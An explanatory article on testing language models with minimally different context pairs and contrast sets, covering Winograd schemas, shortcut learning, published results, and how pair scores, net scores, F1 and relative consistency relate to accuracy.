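# Consistency of model answers across minimally different contexts, and why accuracy alone can mislead

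## What is a minimal context pair, and what does it test?

A minimal context pair is a test item for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It consists of two almost identical texts with the same question about each. Usually the difference between the texts changes the correct answer, and the model earns credit only if it answers correctly both times.

One well-known pair starts from the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." The question is what "it" refers to, and the answer is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase, although every other word is the same. The pair comes from a test of common sense that Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). Their version uses "big"; later papers, including *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues,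 2021), use "large".

Each of these sentences is a context: the text, code or problem statement that a model receives and must use to answer. Swapping "large" for "small" is an answer-changing edit, a small alteration that changes the correct answer. Swapping "brown" for "black" is an answer-preserving edit, because a suitcase's colour doesn't affect what fits in it. A context pair is an original context and a minimally altered version, with the same question asked about both. Levesque and colleagues also put the changed word into their question ("What is too big?"). Asking what "it" refers to keeps the question fixed, so only the context differs.

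The altered version helps detect shortcuts, which are rules that often give the right answer on a test without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure. A model that answers "the trophy" to the original sentence may have worked out which object is too big to fit in the other, or it may have just picked the grammatical subject. Picking the subject is a reasonable guess, since Levesque and colleagues cite studies showing that an ambiguous pronoun in ordinary prose refers more often to the subject of the preceding sentence than to its object.

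*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a neural network that learns to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons are in the other two. The network could be sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the right answer on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on more of them can't show which rule the network uses. Moving a star into a moon's corner does show whether it sorts by position, because the edit changes the misleading cue while keeping the correct answer the same. An answer-changing edit to a text instead changes the correct answer while keeping the cue. For example, the rule "pick the subject" gives "the trophy" for both sentences, which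 is wrong for the "small" sentence.

### From minimal pairs to contrast sets

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, which are words that differ in only one sound, to find out which sounds distinguish meaning in a language. "Pat" and "bat" differ only in their first sound but mean different things, so the contrast between "p" and "b" must distinguish meaning in English. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites the linguist Kenneth Pike's work of the 1940s for the term "minimal pair".

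The computer scientist Terry Winograd published a pair in 1972 that works similarly for whole sentences. City councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. The pronoun means the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. Anyone translating the sentence into French has to know who "they" are, because the French pronoun has a gender. This was Winograd's practical reason for caring about the difference, according to *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, an online list of such pairs.

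Levesque and colleagues turned the pattern into a general format for test questions. A Winograd schema mentions two parties and uses a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. It also contains a special word that can be swapped for an alternate, so that the sentence still makes sense but the answer changes. In one of their examples, Joan thanks Susan for the help she had given, or for the help she had received. "She" refers to Susan in the first version and Joan in the second. They argue that "give" and "receive" appear in similar contexts in ordinary text, so a trick based on word order or typical vocabulary should not work.

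The twin defeats rules that overlook the edited word, but not rules that depend on that word and little else. Levesque and colleagues knew this. In one of their bad examples, women stop taking some pills because "they" are pregnant, or because "they" are carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program that has learned those two associations gets both versions right and can ignore the rest of the sentence.

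In the original challenge, a contestant was to see only one sentence from each pair, so the challenge did not score pairs. The other sentence served only to guard against giveaways in the wording. Scoring both sentences together came later. *Back to Square One*, by Elazar and colleagues, argues for giving a point only when a model gets both right.

Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to existing test sets, recommending that the people who built a test alter some of its items by hand. In one item, an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once she was picked" by NASA. The altered version says "before she was picked", which reverses the order of the two events. The edit has to be small so that it preserves any accidental patterns of wording in the original. A model relying on those patterns should then repeat its old answer and get the new item wrong.

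An original test item together with one or more such altered versions is a contrast set. The formal definition begins with an original item $x$, which Gardner and colleagues call the pivot, and its correct answer $y$. Let $d(x, x')$ measure the distance between $x$ and some other input $x'$. The local decision boundary around $x$ is the set of all nearby inputs, each with its own correct answer:

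$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this collection, typically one with $y' \neq y$. Write $\hat{y}(x')$ for the model's answer to $x'$. The model has contrast consistency on the set if

$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

In the trophy example, $x$ is the "large" sentence and $y$ is "the trophy", while $x'$ is the "small" sentence and $y'$ is "the suitcase". *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) defines consistency as the proportion of sets in which the model answers every item correctly, so a single wrong answer fails the whole set. When every set has two items, this proportion is the pair score, one of several scores that researchers compute from the same answers.

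The definition is less precise than the notation suggests. Nobody has a good formula for $d$ in ordinary language, so Gardner and colleagues rely on experts to judge what counts as a small change. The word "typically" also allows edits that preserve the answer. Gardner and colleagues include the original item when they measure consistency, but Johnson and Marasović note that some authors use "contrast set" for the altered items alone. Without the original, a set with one altered item is a single question, so "every item correct" measures only ordinary accuracy.

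Contrast sets are also broader than context pairs because they can change the question. For the reading test DROP, Gardner and colleagues edited some of the questions, for instance by replacing "shortest" with "longest", and left the passage unchanged. Such an edit tests whether a model reads the question carefully, whereas a context pair changes only the passage, to test whether the model uses it.

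### Other tests with similar names

"Consistency" has many meanings in this field. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that there is no agreed definition and that some authors use the word without defining it.

Consistency often means agreement across paraphrases. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, define it as behaviour that stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. To measure this, they wrote 328 paraphrased fill-in-the-blank queries covering 38 kinds of factual relation. A model should give the same answer to each paraphrase of a query, whereas an answer-changing pair requires it to give different answers. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as when a model names the same incorrect capital city under every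 phrasing.

Other authors use "consistency" to mean agreement across repeated runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, asks each question ten times without editing it and defines consistency as the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all ten runs. Randomness also matters for context pairs, because a model might answer the two versions differently by chance and not because of the edit. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which compares answers across paraphrases, turns off the random word choice to deal with this problem.

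In *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data*, Yan and Liu (2026) distinguish these measures within one study design and add another that people easily confuse with a pair score. The model grades the sensitivity of information in online medical consultations, with Level 5 the most sensitive. A statement that a patient has a diagnosis of syphilis belongs at Level 5, and a statement that doctors have ruled syphilis out belongs at Level 2. Their pairwise exact accuracy requires both grades to be right, so it is a pair score. Their contrastive relation accuracy requires only that the grades be in the right order, so a model that answers Level 4 and Level 1 passes even though both grades are wrong.

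An earlier testing method, CheckList, also checks the relation between two answers. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) modelled it on software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy*. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes two of its test types. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the model's output, and a directional expectation test makes one that should change it in a particular way. CheckList compares the two outputs with each other and does not check whether either is correct, as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out.

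Adversarial examples also involve small edits, but Gardner and colleagues consider them almost the opposite of contrast sets, because the edit changes the model's answer but not the correct one. In an example from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), a model reads a paragraph about John Elway playing in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38 and has to name the quarterback who was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang add a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The correct answer is still Elway, so a model that switches to Dean has failed.

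The two methods also differ in how people choose the edit. Jia and Liang's main procedure tries several added sentences on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Gardner and colleagues want editors to work without seeing any model's answers, because a set that targets one model's quirks is less informative about the task.

Grammar tests also use the term "minimal pair". *BLiMP* (2019) contains 67 collections of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, such as "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, averaged over its words and word fragments. Each pair is scored by this single comparison, and the model answers no question about either sentence. It therefore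 cannot give the same answer to both versions, which is the mistake that context pairs are best at catching.

### Why a test needs both kinds of edit

Jia and Liang distinguish overly sensitive models, which treat inputs with the same meaning as different, from overly stable models, which treat inputs with different meanings as the same. To see why one kind of edit will not find both faults, we can imagine three answerers who are all right about the original trophy sentence.

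| Imagined answerer | "large" becomes "small" (correct: suitcase) | "brown" becomes "black" (correct: trophy) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "the trophy" | trophy, wrong | trophy, right |
| Switches its answer whenever any word changes | suitcase, right | suitcase, wrong |
| Works out which object is the wrong size | suitcase, right | trophy, right |

The answerer that always picks the trophy passes every answer-preserving pair whose original it gets right. Harmless edits, such as changing the colour of the suitcase or the tense of the verb, would never reveal that it ignores the sentence. An answer-changing edit does, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions must get at least one wrong when the correct answers differ. *Lost with a Map* (2026), a study of how models keep track of a conversation, explains that requiring both answers to be right has this effect. If the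 two sentences are scored separately, the same answerer still gets one right, so a respectable accuracy can hide failed pairs.

The answerer that switches at any change has the opposite record. It passes the answer-changing pair without knowing anything about trophies, because with only two candidates, switching away from the old answer gives the new one. (With three or more candidates, it could switch to a wrong one.) It fails when only the colour changes, because the answer should stay the same. A contrast set that includes both kinds of edit, and counts as passed only if every answer is correct, rules out both answerers.

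Kinds of edit do not match kinds of fault perfectly, though. Adding the sentence about Jeff Dean is an answer-preserving edit, so a model that changes its answer looks overly sensitive to irrelevant text. Jia and Liang argue that the model is instead overly stable, because it cannot distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. A changed answer after an answer-preserving edit therefore establishes that something irrelevant affected the model, but finding out why takes further tests.

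## How can a model score well on accuracy and still fail many pairs?

Test writers have habits, so some kinds of question rarely appear in tests. Gardner and colleagues call these omissions systematic gaps. One of their examples is SNLI, a large test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in SNLI's contradictions but almost never in items where the second sentence follows from the first. This pattern comes from the writers' habits rather than from logic, since someone who has to contradict a sentence about a man jogging can simply write that the man is sleeping.

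Because of the gap, a model can use the crude rule of never answering "follows" when "sleeping" appears, and the test contains almost no items on which that rule would be wrong. Researchers also usually split one large set of items at random into training and test sets, so both sets have the same gap. A model can then learn the rule in training and score well with it on the test. A larger test doesn't help if people write the new items in the same way.

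An edit that changes the correct answer can supply the missing kind of item. Suppose the first sentence is "A man jogs in the park" and the second is "The man is sleeping", which contradicts it. If "jogs" becomes "naps", the second sentence follows from the first. The second sentence still contains "sleeping", so the crude rule still excludes "follows", which is now the correct answer.

Every Winograd pair includes a sentence that a rule such as "choose the candidate mentioned last" gets wrong. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that such a rule is therefore right on exactly half the sentences, however well it works on ordinary prose.

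Gaps can also involve the structure of a text. In the reading test DROP, when a question asks which event came first, the answer is typically the event the paragraph mentions first, so a model can often answer without working out the dates. The most frequent answer to DROP's "How many...?" questions is 2.

### How accuracy limits the pair score

Item accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, counting the two questions in each pair separately. The pair score depends on whether the errors fall in the same pairs or different ones, which item accuracy does not show.

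Let $A$ be item accuracy and $P$ the pair score. Let $S$ be the share of pairs with exactly one correct answer, and $W$ the share with none. Every pair belongs to one of the three groups, and a pair with one correct answer contributes half its questions to item accuracy:

$$P + S + W = 1, \qquad A = P + \tfrac{1}{2}S$$

The second equation shows that $P$ can't exceed $A$. Replacing $S$ with $1 - P - W$ and rearranging gives

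$$P = 2A - 1 + W$$

Since $W$ can't be negative, $P$ is at least $2A - 1$. It can't be negative either, so

$$\max(0,\; 2A - 1) \;\le\; P \;\le\; A$$

A model with 75% accuracy on 200 questions, arranged in 100 pairs, makes 50 errors. If every error falls in a different pair, 50 pairs fail and the pair score is 50%. If the errors fall two to a pair, only 25 pairs fail and the pair score is 75%. When there are two possible answers and the correct one differs within each pair, a model that gives the same answer to both questions has 50% accuracy and a pair score of 0.

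| Model, on 100 pairs | Item accuracy | Pairs with both right | Pairs with one right | Pairs with none right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors all in different pairs | 75% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Errors two to a pair | 75% | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Same answer to both halves | 50% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Knowing the accuracy of each half narrows the range. Let $a$ be the accuracy on the original versions and $b$ the accuracy on the altered ones. A model can't pass more pairs than it has correct answers on its weaker half. It fails at most $(1 - a) + (1 - b)$ of the pairs, which happens when no pair contains two errors. So

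$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(a,\; b)$$

A model that gets 90% of the originals and 60% of the altered versions right has an overall accuracy of 75%, but its pair score must be between 50% and 60%. The gap between originals and altered versions can be much wider if the model uses a shortcut. If there are two possible answers, and the edit changes which one is correct but leaves in place a cue the model relies on entirely, then a cue that is right for 90% of the originals is right for only 10% of the altered versions, and the model passes no pairs. Anyone who tested it only on the originals would report 90% accuracy.

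Rearranging the same equations gives the share of pairs with exactly one correct answer, $S = 2(A - P)$, and the share with none, $W = 1 - 2A + P$. Readers can therefore calculate both shares even when a study reports only item accuracy $A$ and the pair score $P$. When there are only two possible answers, a pair with one correct answer is a same-answer failure, in which the model gave the same answer to both versions although the correct answers differ. A pair with no correct answers is a reversed pair, in which the model changed its answer in the wrong direction.

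### The 2020 contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues checked whether such gaps mattered in practice by building contrast sets for ten existing tests. Researchers who knew the tests well, usually the people who had created them, made the edits. For most tests, an edit took one to three minutes on average, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items.

Some edits took much longer. Three people spent about 70 hours editing 588 film reviews, or about seven minutes per review, because reversing a review's verdict can mean changing several phrases in a long text. Edits for a grammar test took 10 to 15 minutes each. Few of the test's sentences could be changed in the required way, and the editor had to find a replacement that sounded natural, then redo part of the grammatical analysis.

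For each test, Gardner and colleagues took a model that was at or near the best at the time and trained it on the original training items. Consistency is again the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. Seven of the ten results follow, in per cent.

| Test and task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
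| IMDb: is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support or oppose a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| MATRES: which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: questions about numbers and events in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

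Every model did worse on the edited items, and the consistency scores were lower still. The rows are hard to compare, though, because DROP's first two scores give partial credit and the sets differ in size. An NLVR2 set contains about three items and a BoolQ set about six, so a model has more chances to fail a set than a pair, and the limits for pairs do not apply.

The grammar test, UD English, consists of pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", and "They demanded talks with great urgency", where it belongs to "demanded". The program got 97 of the 150 original sentences and 69 of the 150 edited ones right, but it got both sentences right in only 26 pairs. In 114 pairs it got exactly one right. Gardner and colleagues explain that the program almost always links "with" to the same word, whether "demanded" or "talks",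 even when the rest of the phrase changes. Programs of this design had scored 95.7% on a standard grammar test. Part of the gap comes from the choice of sentences, since the program got only 64.7% of the originals right, against about 79% for prepositions in general.

Lower scores on edited items could also mean that the edited items are harder. To check this, team members who had not made the edits answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four tests.

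| Test | People: original | People: edited | Change for people | Change for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | −0.4 | −9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | −6.8 | −15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | −3.0 | −15.2 |

(Quoref and ROPES are reading tests. Quoref requires working out whom a text refers to, and ROPES requires applying a general statement to a new situation.)

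For IMDb, PERSPECTRUM and ROPES, extra difficulty explains little of the model's fall. For Quoref, it may explain a good part, since people lost almost half as many points as the model. The comparison also leaves out DROP, which had the largest fall of the ten datasets. Some of DROP's edits deliberately added a reasoning step.

A breakdown of 100 edited DROP items suggests that the extra steps were not the main problem. The model scored 67.5 on items with an added step, 53.2 on items that reversed the meaning of part of the question, and 47.3 on items that changed the order of events. Changing the order of events removes the gap described earlier, because the order of the paragraph no longer reliably indicates the answer. Each group contained fewer than 40 items, so the figures are rough, but their ranking is what one would expect from a model that relied on the shortcut.

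### Scoring Winograd twins together

The Winograd format was meant to exclude shortcuts, yet by 2019 models were scoring about 90% on it. Elazar and colleagues suspected that scores were this high partly because each sentence was scored separately. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 Winograd-style sentences written by crowd workers, with a blank in place of the pronoun. They then tested it on 136 pairs from the original Winograd collection and 284 from WinoGrande.

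On the original sentences, item accuracy was 89.71% and the pair score was 79.41%. On WinoGrande, they were 71.49% and 58.45%. The model had scored 78.3% on the WinoGrande test items before Elazar and colleagues removed the sentences without a twin, so those sentences were easier, possibly because they contained more clues that gave away the answer.

These percentages imply that RoBERTa made 28 errors on the original collection, each in a different pair. Every failed pair was therefore a same-answer failure, and the pair score was as low as the item accuracy allows. On WinoGrande, the percentages imply 118 failed pairs, of which 74 were same-answer failures and 44 were reversed. Ignoring the edited word can't explain the reversed pairs, because the model changed its answer.

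Elazar and colleagues also looked for leftover cues by deleting text that a reader needs. One control removes both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other keeps only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. People couldn't do this reliably, so a model that beats guessing must be getting help from somewhere else. (Guessing passes a quarter of such pairs.)

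| Pair score (%) | Full text | Candidates removed | Only the part with the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd sentences | 79.41 | 40.35 | 33.88 |
| Same, without sentences solvable by word association | 79.09 | 34.41 | 25.00 |
| WinoGrande | 58.45 | 31.05 | 22.34 |

The middle row leaves out 37 sentences that human annotators judged solvable by association, such as one where crutches should soon be "unnecessary", a word that suits crutches better than ankles. Removing these sentences lowers the control scores but does not bring both down to chance, so the annotators seem to have missed some cues. WinoGrande has fewer such cues, presumably because its makers used an algorithm to discard items that simple classifiers could solve.

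RoBERTa also answered both versions of the trophy sentence correctly under both controls. Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the sentence. They found the sentence on several websites, two of which appear in an index of the web data that RoBERTa's developers reported using.

Scores on the controls depend on the training method. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different method, item accuracy on the original sentences was again 89.71%, but the control scores fell to 29.82% and 22.31%. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how well they score on incomplete text.

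A further experiment tested models zero-shot, meaning without any training on Winograd-style sentences. These models had learned to fill in missing words, so Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and removed the special word: "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ...". The model had to choose "large" or "small". The twin sentence ends "because the suitcase is too ...", with the same two choices.

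On WinoGrande, all six models had item accuracies between 52% and 59%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Their pair scores ranged from 7.64% to 20.83%, all below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guessed would get exactly one sentence right in about half the pairs. These models did so in 76% to 90% of them, so they usually preferred the same word whichever noun the sentence contained. Elazar and colleagues describe this performance as random, but it is more regular than guessing would produce.

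Two of the models did much better on the original Winograd sentences. The large version of RoBERTa passed 47.83% of the pairs, and the largest version of ALBERT, a related model, passed 57.61%. Without the associative sentences, they still passed 42.47% and 54.79%. Elazar and colleagues give more weight to WinoGrande because it has fewer cues, and conclude that the models had acquired little common sense before being trained for the task. That conclusion seems too strong for these two models. Many WinoGrande sentences are also unnatural, such as "I bought a steel property at the same time as my wooden property", so a model might fail them for reasons other than lacking common sense.

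On a separate set of test items, ALBERT's pair score rose from 17% with no training to 53% after training on 2,000 WinoGrande examples, but another 14,000 examples raised it only to 64%. Elazar and colleagues argue that the model learned much of what it needed from the examples themselves. For instance, a sentence about a property of steel might teach it that steel is hard, which helps with a Winograd sentence about a steel ball but not with one about styrofoam. They also mention that ALBERT may already have had some of the knowledge and learned from the first examples how to reason with it.

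### Winograd-style tests since then

The original challenge lasted less than a decade. At its only competition, in 2016, the best program scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. By November 2019, a model had reached 90.1% on the Winograd sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's three creators, accept that AI has largely beaten it, but they do not accept that this demonstrates common sense. They also observe that Elazar and colleagues focused on models trained on labelled examples, so that criticism does not cover later models that succeeded without such training.

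GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tested whether models score as well when the sentences are reworded. They rewrote WinoGrande's validation sentences to put the blank at the end without changing the answers. All ten open models in their main comparison did worse, and the best of them, the largest version of Llama 2, fell from 78% to 70%.

Memorisation explains little of this. Gevers and colleagues found only 22 of the validation sentences in the training data of the first Llama models, and the models were not significantly better on those. Memorisation is a more serious problem for the original Winograd sentences, 58.2% of which appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Rewording a sample of 100 of them lowered the largest Llama 2 model's accuracy from 88% to 66%.

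Gevers and colleagues suggest that the fall on WinoGrande may also be due to the scoring, which changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, they filled the blank with each candidate and compared how probable the model found the words that followed. In the reworded sentences nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. They suggest that the second method better measures whether the model can work out which candidate the blank refers to.

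Newer models make few mistakes on the original sentences. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, removed faulty questions from a sample and gave the remaining 195 to models available in January 2025. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 3 errors, OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting made 5, and two versions of GPT-4o made 10 and 12. Mistral Small, a weaker model, made 39.

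Most of the models failed a sentence in which someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Here "it" refers to the coffee, although one normally expects pens to be full of ink. In the twin sentence, "it" gets full of coffee and refers to the pen, so a model that answers "the pen" both times gets one of the two sentences right but fails the pair.

Vendrow and colleagues scored the sentences singly, but a model's accuracy limits how low its pair score could be. Mistral Small's 80% accuracy would allow a pair score anywhere from 60% to 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made so few errors that its pair score could not fall below about 97%, so testing a model that strong on these sentences can no longer reveal many failed pairs.

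## Which scores summarise a model's answers to pairs?

A pair score counts the pairs a model passes but doesn't show how it fails the others. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. Each pair has a flawed version, where "yes" is correct, and a repaired version, where "no" is correct. The model passes the pair if it gets both right. It can fail by saying "yes" to both, "no" to both, or "no" to the flawed version and "yes" to the repaired one.

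Let $C$, $Y$, $N$ and $R$ be the shares of pairs with these four outcomes, so that $C + Y + N + R = 1$. The pair score $P$ is the share of correct pairs, and the net score $D$ subtracts the reversed pairs from it:

$$P = C, \qquad D = C - R$$

The table shows these scores and some more familiar ones for two imagined models, each tested on 100 pairs. It also shows results for an answerer that always says "yes" and average results for one that flips a coin.

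| | Model A | Model B | Always "yes" | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| Both "yes" | 50 | 15 | 100 | 25 |
| Both "no" | 15 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Reversed | 5 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| **Pair score** | 30% | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| **Net score** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Accuracy, both versions** | 62.5% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| **Accuracy, flawed versions only** | 80% | 55% | 100% | 50% |
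| **F1** | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Model B passes more pairs, but Model A does better on every other score. This is because B changes its answer in 70 pairs and gets the direction right in only 40 of them (57%), while A changes its answer in 35 pairs and gets the direction right in 30 (86%).

### What would a model that ignores the edit score?

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, compare models with a simple null model. This imagined answerer says "yes" with probability $p$ whichever version it sees, and answers the two versions independently. Its four outcomes are

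$$C = R = p(1-p), \qquad Y = p^2, \qquad N = (1-p)^2$$

Correct and reversed pairs are equally common, so the net score is zero for every $p$. The pair score is 25% for a coin flip, where $p = 0.5$, but under 5% when $p = 0.95$. A model that nearly always says "yes" could therefore have a pair score well below the coin flip's and still beat a null model that says "yes" equally often.

Model A answers "yes" 67.5% of the time. A null model with the same rate would average about 22 correct and 22 reversed pairs, whereas A has 30 correct and 5 reversed. Model B answers "yes" half the time, so its null model would average 25 of each. B has 40 correct and 30 reversed, both more than expected.

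A more realistic null model reads the text that the two versions share and overlooks only the edit. It might find one piece of code suspicious and another harmless, so its probability of saying "yes" varies from pair to pair. Let $p$ be the average of these probabilities and $V$ their variance. Then

$$C = R = p(1-p) - V, \qquad Y = p^2 + V, \qquad N = (1-p)^2 + V$$

The net score is still zero, but the answerer now gives the same answer to both versions more often and passes fewer pairs. An answerer that ignores the edit can pass a pair only if its answers are partly random, so if its answer for each piece of code is fixed, it passes none. Cichoń and Dmitruk found more repeated answers than the simple null model predicts in nearly all the models they tested.

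A model can react to the edit and still have a net score near zero. An answerer that ignores the edit gives the same answer twice in at least half of the pairs on average, because $Y + N$ in these formulas can't be less than 0.5. Model B does so in only 30 of 100 pairs, so it almost certainly reacts to the edit, often in the wrong way.

If a model's probabilities are available, they give the expected net score directly. Suppose it says "yes" with probability $u$ to the flawed version and $v$ to the repaired one. With independent answers, the pair is correct with probability $u(1-v)$ and reversed with probability $v(1-u)$. The difference is

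$$u(1-v) - v(1-u) = u - v$$

The net score measures how far the edit moves the model towards the right answer, averaged over all pairs. If "yes" falls from 60% to 50%, the pair contributes 0.10.

### What accuracy and F1 leave out

A correct pair contains two right answers, a same-answer failure contains one, and a reversed pair contains none. On a complete set of pairs with opposite answers, therefore,

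$$\text{accuracy} = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(Y + N) = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - C - R) = \frac{1 + D}{2}$$

Accuracy over both versions and the net score thus rank models in the same order. RoBERTa's 71.49% on the WinoGrande pairs corresponds to a net score of 0.43. The identity fails if some answers are missing or if there are more than two possible answers. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed the same quantity as the net score in 1950 for rating medical tests, where it is the share of sick people the test detects plus the share of healthy people it clears, minus one.

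Accuracy and the pair score together give the shares of same-answer failures and reversed pairs, while accuracy alone doesn't show how the errors are distributed across pairs. Adding the model's overall rate of "yes" answers separates the pairs with two "yes" answers from those with two "no" answers, which gives the shares of all four outcomes.

Accuracy on the originals alone can be much more misleading. If the originals are the flawed versions, a model that always answers "yes" gets 100%.

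F1 has a similar weakness. It combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of flawed versions that the model flags. With $p$ now standing for the model's overall rate of "yes" answers,

$$F_1 = \frac{2(C + Y)}{1 + 2p}$$

Pairs in which the model says "yes" twice add to the numerator of this fraction, just as correct pairs do. For the simple null model, F1 is $2p/(1+2p)$, which rises to 0.67 when the model always says "yes". That is almost as high as Model A's 0.68 and well above Model B's 0.55.

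Real results show the same weakness. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared scores over 42 combinations of model and test, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and near 0 when they are unrelated. F1 correlated at 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model said "yes" twice, but at only 0.16 with the pair score. They recommend reporting all four outcomes along with the net score, and never reporting a score for single functions on its own.

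### Graded answers

Some tests give partial credit, so an answer isn't simply right or wrong. Elazar and colleagues suggest giving each group of similar items its worst score. If $f(x_{ij})$ is the score for version $j$ of item $i$, then

$$\text{group score}(x_i) = \min_j f(x_{ij})$$

The worst-case score is the lower of a model's scores on the two versions. A model that scores 0.9 on the original and 0.4 on the altered version gets 0.4, while one that scores 0.65 on both gets 0.65. An ordinary average would rate them equally. Elazar and colleagues argue that a weak answer to one version casts doubt on the good answer to the other. When every score is 0 or 1, the minimum is the same as the ordinary pair score. For measures where lower is better, such as an error rate, the worst score is the maximum.

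The minimum score tends to fall as a group grows. If scores were random and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the lowest of two would average 1/3 and the lowest of five would average 1/6. This makes results for groups of different sizes hard to compare.

Partial credit can also reward a model for ignoring the edit. Suppose the correct answer changes from "the red car" to "the blue car", and the score is the share of matching words. A model that says "the red car" both times gets 1 for the original and 0.67 for the altered version, so its group score is 0.67. Grading the original's correct answer as a response to the altered version shows how much credit a model can get this way.

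### Relative consistency

A more accurate model will usually pass more pairs, even if it has no special tendency to get both halves right. Johnson and Marasović therefore use a measure called relative consistency, which compares a model's pair score with the score expected from its accuracy.

Suppose a model answers $a$ of the $2n$ questions in $n$ pairs correctly. If every way of distributing those $a$ right answers is equally likely, the probability that exactly $c$ pairs are completely right is

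$$\Pr(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The denominator counts all the ways to choose which $a$ questions the model gets right. In the numerator, the first factor counts the ways to choose the $c$ passed pairs, which use up $2c$ right answers. The second counts the ways to choose which other pairs contain one of the remaining $a - 2c$ right answers, and the power of 2 counts the ways to choose which question in each of those pairs is right. With two pairs and two right answers, for example, there are six arrangements. Two put both right answers in one pair and four split them, so the chance of passing a pair is one in three.

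Relative consistency adds up these probabilities for every number of passed pairs up to the model's own:

$$RC(c, a) = \sum_{c' \le c} \Pr(c' \mid a)$$

A value near 100% means that the model passes about as many pairs as an equally accurate model is likely to pass at most. Johnson and Marasović give an example with 100 pairs. One model has 65% accuracy and passes 45 pairs, and another has 75% accuracy and passes 55. The second is better for practical use, but its relative consistency is 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first. The formula predicts about 42 passed pairs for the first model and 56 for the second, so the first does better than expected and the second slightly worse.

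They also reanalysed some of the contrast sets by Gardner and colleagues. The grammar program and the model tested on ROPES, a reading test, had nearly the same pair scores, 17.3% and 17.6%. But the grammar program's accuracy was 55.3%, which would normally give a pair score of about 31%, so its relative consistency was close to zero. The ROPES model's accuracy was only 40.1%, and its relative consistency was 97.8%.

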